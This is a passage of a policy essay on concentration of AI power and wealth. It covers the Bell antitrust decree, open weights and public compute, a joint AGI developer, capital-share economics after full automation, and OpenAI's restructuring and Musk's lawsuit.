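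The increase came mostly from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%. Citations from everyone else rose by about 6%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree, did not cite Bell's patents more often afterward. This makes it unlikely that Bell's fields happened to become more popular at the same time.

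The 17% gain is modest, equal to about 20 extra citations a year for every thousand patents. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree. They also found about 25% more patents during the first years in narrow technical fields that contained a freed Bell patent than in similar fields that did not. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry get started.

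Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found no increase in citations to Bell's patents in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Anyone could now make a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. The published version of the study (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. The government sued again in 1974 and broke up the Bell System in the 1980s.

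For AI, this suggests that a licence will do little for a newcomer that can't get chips or reach customers. Bell's patents were already public, so its rivals needed only permission to use them, but an AI developer keeps its model's weights and training methods secret, and a court would have to make it hand them over. A developer that must license its model to anyone also can't turn away a customer it considers dangerous.

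Bell's research held up well after the decree, but that is weak evidence about how AI investors would react. Regulators let Bell earn a steady return on its investment, and it could still charge reasonable fees for new patents. OpenAI's investors have no such guarantee. If they expected a court to make OpenAI give away its next model, they would probably invest less in it.

### Open weights and public computing power

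When a developer releases a model's weights, people who have downloaded the model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or comes to dislike them. Open models have also helped to push AI prices down. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer also gives up revenue, and it can stop releasing newer models. A law could require release after a delay of a year or two, which would give the developer time to earn a return and outsiders time to look for dangers. During the delay, though, the newest and most powerful models would remain in few hands.

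An open model is little use to someone who can't run it, so some people also want publicly owned data centres. Universities and start-ups could then rent computing power without depending on a competitor, and the government could require safety tests in return. These centres would be expensive, partly because they would have to replace their chips every few years. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, ten times the budget of a $5 billion public centre. Public centres would probably buy their chips from Nvidia, which would leave Nvidia's monopoly in place. A government could also refuse to rent computing power to its critics, so users would be safest with both public and private suppliers.

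### A joint developer

Some proposals would instead replace competing companies with one developer that many countries jointly own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, so the number of leading projects might fall from about four to one. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further and be more bureaucratic.

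A joint developer would prevent any one company or country from controlling the technology, provided its members shared control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes, under an arrangement that expires on a set date. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not later violate their sovereignty. Such assurances may be hard to make credible, like any promise from a country far ahead in AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls this kind of project the best feasible option, but raises concerns about slow decisions and concentrated power.

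### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Many people who favor having one project, or only a few, do so for safety. Developers that fear losing a race may skip tests. In the model by Bova and colleagues, five racing firms are about twice as likely to cause a disaster as two. A government can also supervise one developer more closely than twenty, and a single careful developer can pause without losing the lead to a careless rival.

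The main reply is that a single developer would have no rival to check it. If its leaders planned a coup, nobody else would have AI good enough to expose or resist them. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that having several projects may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the question very unclear but tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, because it concentrates power. A single Western project would not end the race either, since China would still have its own developers. Nor would it clearly make the technology harder to steal. Forethought notes that one project could spend more on security but might also provoke earlier and larger attacks.

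Small changes in risk can determine whether one developer is safer than several. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and that a lone developer also brings a 10% chance that its leaders seize power. The combined risk is 11.8%. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If competition reduces the risk of a takeover to 2%, the combined risk is 11.4%, slightly lower than with one developer. But if racing also raises each developer's accident risk from 2% to 3%, the combined risk is 15.8%, four percentage points higher than with one developer.

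Governments can get some of the safety benefits without a monopoly. They can impose the same tests on every developer and let competitors share safety research. They could also allow only one closely supervised project to train the most powerful models, and require it to license them to competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers would then have a choice of suppliers, and developers in the same country would not race each other to train the most powerful models. But the project's staff would still have the most capable model first, so this arrangement would reduce the danger of high prices much more than the danger of a coup.

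## Whether capital would stay in few hands

A dozen competing AI companies could all have the same few thousand main shareholders. If machines then did nearly all the work, other people would find it hard to become owners, because most families save from their wages. How much redistribution a country needs depends partly on whether large fortunes would shrink on their own or keep growing faster than everyone else's wealth.

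The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so without strong redistribution they pull ahead until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a reply, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in December 2025. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy.

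### Why accumulation used to limit itself

Suppose capital earns 40% of national income and workers earn 60%, and the rich save so much that there is soon twice as much capital per worker. The effect on capital's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines get cheaper. If capital per worker grows by a factor k, then in a competitive economy the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

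k^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital halves the ratio of capital income to wages, and capital's share falls from 40% to 25%. The owners have twice as many machines, but each machine earns so much less that their combined income shrinks relative to wages. If σ is 2, one doubling raises capital's share from 40% to about 49%, and ten doublings raise it to 96%.

Piketty's account, which Rognlie (2015) calls the "accumulation view", holds only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not replaced American labour as easily as this requires. They also cite the steady growth of the leading economies as evidence that people have been a bottleneck. Otherwise, capital could have sustained growth without them, and each improvement in technology could have raised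 the growth rate permanently.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Adding robots would then remain useful without adding people to operate them, and the share of income going to capital owners would approach 100%. The distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of capital, which is far less equal.

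Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and at least about 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the shares owned by American households, while the poorer half held 1%. The poorer half has about half of its wealth in housing, which does not help build robots.

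If everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the richest to save a larger fraction and earn higher returns than average, so the gap would keep widening.

For example, suppose one household has wealth of 100 and another has 10, and both earn a return of 10% a year. The richer household saves half of its return, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. The poorer one saves a tenth, so its wealth grows by 1%.

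| After 30 years | Richer household | Poorer household | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 432 | 13.5 | 32 times |
| Both save half of their return | 432 | 43 | 10 times |
| The richer household earns 12% | 574 | 13.5 | 43 times |
| The poorer household also earns wages of 20 a year and saves a tenth of them | 432 | 83 | 5 times |

The last row shows why wages matter. The poorer household halves the gap if it has a job, even though it saves only a tenth of all its income. It still gets richer without a job, but it falls further behind the richer household.

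Rich people can earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot value. Anthropic's flotation let ordinary savers buy its shares, but the company was already worth well over $1 trillion.

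Private companies create new fortunes because their founders and early staff get large stakes. If AI systems became the entrepreneurs, those stakes would go to investors. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average by importing equipment that made their underused workers more productive, but factories run by robots would not need those workers.

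### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep wealth inequality from becoming extreme. They especially favour taxing large inheritances. People generally care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. They accept that taxing capital would slow growth.

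The tax would also be hard to enforce. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. If automation raised returns to 100% a year, this would take about seven months. A country that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful for the others to make it adopt the tax.

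### When money can buy talent

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) gives another reason to expect old fortunes to last. Exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX started two years later and had much less funding for most of Blue Origin's history, but it became far more successful. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay.

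AI researchers would be much easier to hire than human ones, because once one system had proved itself, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run copies of it. A founder with $10,000 and a brilliant idea might then compete with an investor who had $1 billion and could run 100,000 times as many equally brilliant researchers. Investors could also start hundreds of companies with AI systems in charge and no human founder. L Rudolf L imagines children living in their parents' shadow, "with social mobility extinct".

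Trammell and Patel concede that, for now, AI helps entrepreneurs because small teams can do more without hiring. After automation, people could also still get rich by luck. If a million people each put $10,000 into a risky venture, a few of them would probably become very rich, and Trammell and Patel think that unusually risky investment would be a poor person's only hope of catching up. But getting rich that way is like winning a lottery, which most people wouldn't call social mobility.

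L Rudolf L later explained that the essay was mainly about power and whether people who start with nothing can still change society, concerns that money for everyone would not resolve. The essay also expresses doubt that voters would level out wealth, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes all the large falls in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

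### Whether returns would fall

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will reach zero, partly because AI hardware loses its value quickly. If it loses 30% a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Once a new machine would earn less than that, the stock of machines stops growing. Capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%, and people would still have some wages to save from.

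The progress that makes hardware obsolete also makes its replacement cheaper, which lowers the return investors need. Albrecht accepts that cheaper robots would push in this direction but doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger. Marciniak cites a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises the return on wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate. In any case, a capital share of 75% would leave labour with less than half its present share, so workers would catch up much more slowly than they can now.

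Albrecht's criticism of the proposed tax is more damaging. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must earn 10% before tax. Investors therefore build fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. Coordinating the tax worldwide doesn't solve this, because people can spend their money instead of investing it. The objection matters much less once labour earns almost nothing, since wages can hardly fall further, but a heavy tax could hurt workers for decades before then.

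### Land and human company

Land could become the main limit on production once robots were plentiful. That would shift income from the owners of robots to the owners of land, without necessarily giving anything to people who own neither. This shift may also take a long time. Natural resources account for no more than about 5% of income today, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

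Human services could do more for people without capital. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how, with a person whose wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of goods that only a person can provide, such as a live concert. Machines can add up to 10 units of wellbeing and people only 1, so this person cares far more about what machines make. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes on human services is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Someone with a warehouse full of everything would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse.

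Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because new goods can keep drawing spending away from human services. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago, unable to foresee cars and telephones, could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually tire of more horses and yurts and spend nearly all their money on songs. AI could invent new goods much faster, and human services would also have to compete with them for people's time, so people might skip a mediocre concert for something better even if the ticket were free.

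Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, so such human services would have to grow enormously to replace today's wages. Trammell grants that they might, since people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch machines. But if most of the money went to a few stars, the labour share could stay high while ordinary people earned very little.

### Whether the owners would keep their property

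The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists what those premises require. AI and robots must replace all labour, and returns must stay high, with the best ones going to large investors. The world must be stable enough for families to pass on their wealth, and governments must not redistribute much of it. He thinks Trammell and Patel also assume, without stating it, that humanity will survive and thrive, and that people, not AI systems, will remain the main owners of capital. Those people must be able to manage it sensibly when AI can outthink them, and everyone must go on respecting property claims, however large. The tax also needs a human government that can collect it.

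Mowshowitz finds this combination implausible. But most of the ways it could fail would not spread wealth more widely. If AI systems ended up owning the capital, nearly everyone, including today's billionaires, would be poor by comparison. If property rights collapsed, whoever controlled the machines would decide who got what.

Government intervention could spread wealth more widely. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander considers this fairly likely. Voters who accept large fortunes while entrepreneurs drive growth may feel differently about immortal heirs who do nothing. Alexander doubts that dividing fortunes among many children would matter much. Compound growth supports his view. A couple with four children leaves each of them a quarter of its wealth, but wealth that grows by 5% a year quadruples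 in about 28 years, so each child could inherit as much as the parents started with.

### How far modest transfers would go

Extreme inequality need not mean poverty. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift amounted to $500,000 for each person on Earth. This would take more than two centuries at 5% annual growth, but a few years if AI made the economy double every few months.

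Such a transfer can greatly raise the poorer household's income and still leave most of the capital with the richer one. Suppose the richer household gives the poorer one 1% of its wealth each year and saves that much less. In the first year the gift is worth 1, which doubles the poorer household's income. After 30 years the gift has grown to more than 3 a year, while the poorer household's own wealth brings in only about 1.3. But if the poorer household spends the gifts, the richer one still has 24 times as much capital, compared with 32 times without the gifts.

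That would satisfy someone who wants everyone to have enough, but the poorer household would still depend on the richer one.

### What the evidence shows so far

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This figure excludes the earnings of self-employed people. At this rate, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. A separate measure of labor's share, covering businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9% in early 2000.

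AI can't explain most of that fall. The share held at 60% to 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001, Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Some of the fall may only reflect changes in accounting rules. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, mentions a paper which found that the labour share had not fallen once its author applied the same rules to every year.

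A lower labour share also does not necessarily mean lower pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, a single labour share maximises wages, and that this share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing the share.

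The labour share also doesn't measure who owns the capital. Shares that an AI company gives an engineer as pay count as labour income, and the dividends earned by a retired nurse's pension fund count as capital income.

Marciniak reports a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, who found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mostly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. That fits the prediction that those who start ahead benefit most, although large firms may have invested more because they were already doing well. The rise in employment does not suggest that AI was replacing their workers. The study can't show whether household wealth became less equal, because a concentrated industry can have millions of shareholders.

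Information about who owns AI companies is incomplete. Anthropic's seven founders together held at least 8% of the company when it went public. Funds and other companies own much of the rest, and a list of shareholders doesn't show how rich the people behind a fund are. If Americans held all of Anthropic in the same proportions as they hold other listed shares, its $1.75 trillion value would come to about $270,000 for each person in the richest 1% and about $100 for each person in the poorer half.

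### Data that would settle the question

Several trends would show whether a fully automated economy was approaching. The most useful may be the amount of human work in the whole supply chain of a robot or a data centre. An automated car wash employs nobody on site, but people still design its machines, mine the metal and drive the lorries. The interview with Imas and Trammell describes statistics that trace labour back through each supplier, and labour still accounts for a large share of the total. If that share fell towards zero for the machines that make other machines, capital would be close to reproducing itself, and Trammell and Patel's main premise would be nearly true.

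Economists could also track the cost of renting AI and robots relative to wages, and the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. If the relative cost falls and the owners' share still rises, firms are replacing workers easily. If both fall, workers are still hard to replace, and accumulating more machines still reduces the owners' share. The test would have to exclude monopoly profits, which can raise capital's share even if no machine replaces anyone.

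Neither test shows who the owners are. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same families for decades and record what they save, what return they earn and whether they can invest in private companies. Tax records could also show how many founders of large new companies grew up without money. If that number held steady after AI systems could run companies on their own, L Rudolf L would be wrong about social mobility. If it collapsed while the richest families kept earning the highest returns, Piketty's prediction would be coming true.

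## What OpenAI's promises have bound it to do

Ownership of AI would be less concentrated if a charity that served everyone held a large part of a leading developer. OpenAI began as such a charity and has promised since 2015 to benefit humanity. It has changed the form of that promise several times as it has become more valuable, and two state attorneys general, a federal judge and a jury have had to deal with the results. OpenAI's history is the longest test at any AI developer of whether anyone can enforce a promise made to everyone.

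### A charity with a charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The original certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain and committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which left its board to decide when that was.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so in a sense the public was due everything OpenAI might earn. But nobody could say which members of the public should get what, or when. The founders' pledges were not very firm either. They announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million.

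OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is more specific about power than about money. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its main duty was to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

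The Charter sets no amount for OpenAI to share, and OpenAI would judge whether power was unduly concentrated or a rival deserved its help. A company can normally rewrite a statement on its own website, and probably no one could have sued over this one when OpenAI published it.

### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for computing and staff. OpenAI limited what each investor could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and later investors were to have lower limits. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

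Suppose an early investor put in I dollars and the stake eventually earned R dollars. If R was more than 100 times I, the nonprofit would receive

R − 100 × I

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore keep up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it and the public would get nothing. If it earned $4 billion, the nonprofit would get $3 billion. If it earned $100 billion, the nonprofit would get $99 billion, or 99% of the total, whereas the highest rate in the illustrative windfall clause was 50%.

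The cap did much better on the six questions than the Charter. It named a recipient, a formula set the amount, and the nonprofit could have sued for what it was owed. But each funding round put more investors ahead of the public, so the total that investors could take kept growing. The board could also renegotiate the terms with investors. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would rise to 3,800-fold after 20 years, and an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year may never reach it.

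Investors had leverage in these negotiations because OpenAI needed so much money. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment in OpenAI, it reserved the right to put in billions less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit stop overseeing the business. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had changed its plan. It did so after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the nonprofit stayed in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*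 (2025).

The final structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

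OpenAI no longer has a profit cap. Every owner, including the Foundation, now holds ordinary stock, whose value can rise without limit, and gains from growth in proportion to its shares.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that mark. That requires growth of about 17% a year. The company was worth about $500 billion at the start, so it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion in 2040, and more if it had issued new shares by then. OpenAI's description gives no formula for the number of shares, so outsiders cannot work out what the warrant would pay.

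Microsoft's rights changed too. Under the old structure, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032, and that an independent panel will check any claim to have built AGI. The panel makes such a claim more credible, but the nonprofit can no longer withhold AGI from its largest commercial partner by declaring that OpenAI has built it.

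### What the public was due before and after

Let V be everything that OpenAI's owners will eventually receive, and C the sum of all the caps. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was less than C, leaving aside any smaller interest it had below the caps. At closing it held 26% of V instead. OpenAI has not published C, so the table uses two invented values. The table leaves out the warrant.

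| Total for all owners (V) | Nonprofit's part if caps total $250 billion | Nonprofit's part if caps total $1 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.75 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

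The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $340 billion with the lower caps, or $1.35 trillion with the higher ones. It does far worse if OpenAI is worth much more than that. If the caps were $1 trillion and OpenAI were worth $20 trillion, the warrant would have to give the Foundation another 69% of the company to make up the difference.

Comparing the 26% stake with the old claim at today's company value would be misleading, because that value is an average over very different futures. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is $1.18 trillion, so a 26% stake is worth about $307 billion on average. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, the old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $9 trillion in the second, for an average of $900 billion. It would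 also pay most in the future where AI had replaced the most workers and people most needed the money.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critics' main financial complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argues that the nonprofit used to hold most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with 26%. He concedes that OpenAI's earlier plan would have been much worse.

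OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), replied in effect that money now is worth more than a claim on huge but uncertain profits later. He wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI has also argued that it could not raise the capital its mission requires without the change, and that the nonprofit's resources will grow with the company.

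That second argument could be right, because a large share of everything above the caps is worthless if the company falls behind. But suppose OpenAI is worth $5 trillion without caps, which makes the Foundation's 26% worth $1.3 trillion. With caps totaling $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received the same amount from a company worth $2.3 trillion. Removing the caps therefore helped the public only if keeping them would have cut OpenAI's value by more than 54%. With caps totaling $250 billion, the figure is 69%.

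Investors put billions into OpenAI while the cap was in force, which suggests that some found it tolerable. This is weaker evidence that investors would accept the cap when funding the hundreds of billions OpenAI expects to spend on computing, especially when they could buy shares in rivals that have no cap.

Delaware's attorney general hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, and California's decision not to object depended on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither Delaware's announcement nor the agreement with California contains a calculation of what the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

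### Who controls the company

The Foundation's most important asset may be its Class N shares, a special class of stock, rather than its 26% stake in the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation may appoint the company's directors while it holds these shares, so an investor who bought half of OpenAI's ordinary shares could not use them to appoint a board. The Foundation may also remove directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or create most kinds of new voting stock.

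The two states also attached conditions about safety. When making decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's. The company must publish the 2018 Charter and report publicly on its progress at least once a year. It must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

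These conditions are much stronger on safety than on sharing. The rule about ignoring shareholders does not cover prices, wages, dividends or access for poor countries, so the directors can weigh profit against the mission when deciding those matters. Neither state set a minimum for the Foundation's spending or said who should benefit from it. The Charter's commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" now has some official standing, because the Delaware Department of Justice expects the company to use the Charter's principles, but nobody has defined "unduly".

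The Foundation can also agree to change much of this. Its board may choose to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general could use that time to ask a court to stop the change, but cannot veto it. OpenAI must pay for any experts needed to review the change. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

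The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive, but it reinstated him within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The board had full legal power throughout, so the episode supports Weissman's worry more than it refutes it.

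The overlap between the boards adds to that worry. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Kolter, and OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would also serve only the Foundation. Directors on both boards must take yearly training, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on where their duties lie. Like a government that owned AI shares, the Foundation would also lose money if it halted a valuable model.

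OpenAI defends the overlap between the charity's board and the company's as a way to keep the business aligned with the mission. Directors who knew nothing about the company would struggle to supervise it, but a charity also needs some directors who would lose nothing by refusing the company's requests.

### Who can sue on humanity's behalf

Unlike a company's unpaid creditors, a charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue when it fails to serve them. If someone in Kenya sued OpenAI for serving its shareholders rather than humanity, a court would almost certainly refuse to hear the case, however strong the evidence, because she has no more right to any particular benefit than 8.2 billion other people.

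Courts have this rule because, if every beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its money on lawyers instead of its purpose, and people who disagreed about that purpose would bring contradictory cases. The law therefore gives the job of suing mainly to a public official, normally the state attorney general in the United States. The Delaware Department of Justice says the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI".

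Some people besides the attorney general can sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority, partly because an attorney general may lack the time or money to pursue every case. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might therefore be able to sue. Someone with a special interest in a charity, such as a patient it has to house, sometimes can too. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to let donors sue, since a gift no longer belongs to the giver, but they may make an exception if the gift was for a specific purpose.

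The attorneys general made OpenAI abandon its first plan, which no beneficiary could have done. But they answer to their own voters. Delaware's attorney general, who represents everyone on Earth in this matter, is elected by a state with about a million residents. California's agreement with OpenAI begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue in California, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. These terms may be good for Californians, but they do nothing for people in countries such as Malawi.

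The San Francisco Superior Court can enforce the agreement, but only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it. If a future attorney general loses interest, there may be nobody else to enforce it.

| | 2015 purpose | 2018 Charter | 2019 profit cap | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | The nonprofit | OpenAI | The for-profit subsidiary | The company, and then the Foundation |
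| To whom | The public | Humanity | The nonprofit | The Foundation, and then the public |
| How much | Everything, but no particular sum to anyone | No amount | All returns above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, perhaps more in 2040 |
| What triggers payment | A decision of the board | OpenAI's own judgement | An investor reaching the cap | Dividends or share sales, then a decision of the Foundation |
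| Who can change the terms | The board, under state supervision | OpenAI | The board and investors, under state supervision | The Foundation's board, with notice to the states for major changes |
| Who can sue | An attorney general or a director | Probably nobody | The nonprofit or an attorney general | The Foundation for its shares, an attorney general for the mission |

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, and accused Microsoft of helping them. California's attorney general declined to join the suit.

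Musk's two claims before the jury were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by using his donations to build a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

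SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, dismiss Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion. He had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. The $134 billion estimate has the same weakness as Simon's 90%.

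According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after it became successful. Musk's side presented a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

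After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide the merits of the dispute. Claims for breach of a charitable trust had a three-year limit, so his generally had to have arisen after early August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had openly created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least that he learned of it, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion on terms that he said removed the profit caps.

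The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested his appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the question of when someone knew about a breach is largely factual.

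The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was "substantive" rather than technical, but it was substantive only about Musk's conduct. No court has decided whether OpenAI kept its promise, including whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether anyone breached it or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

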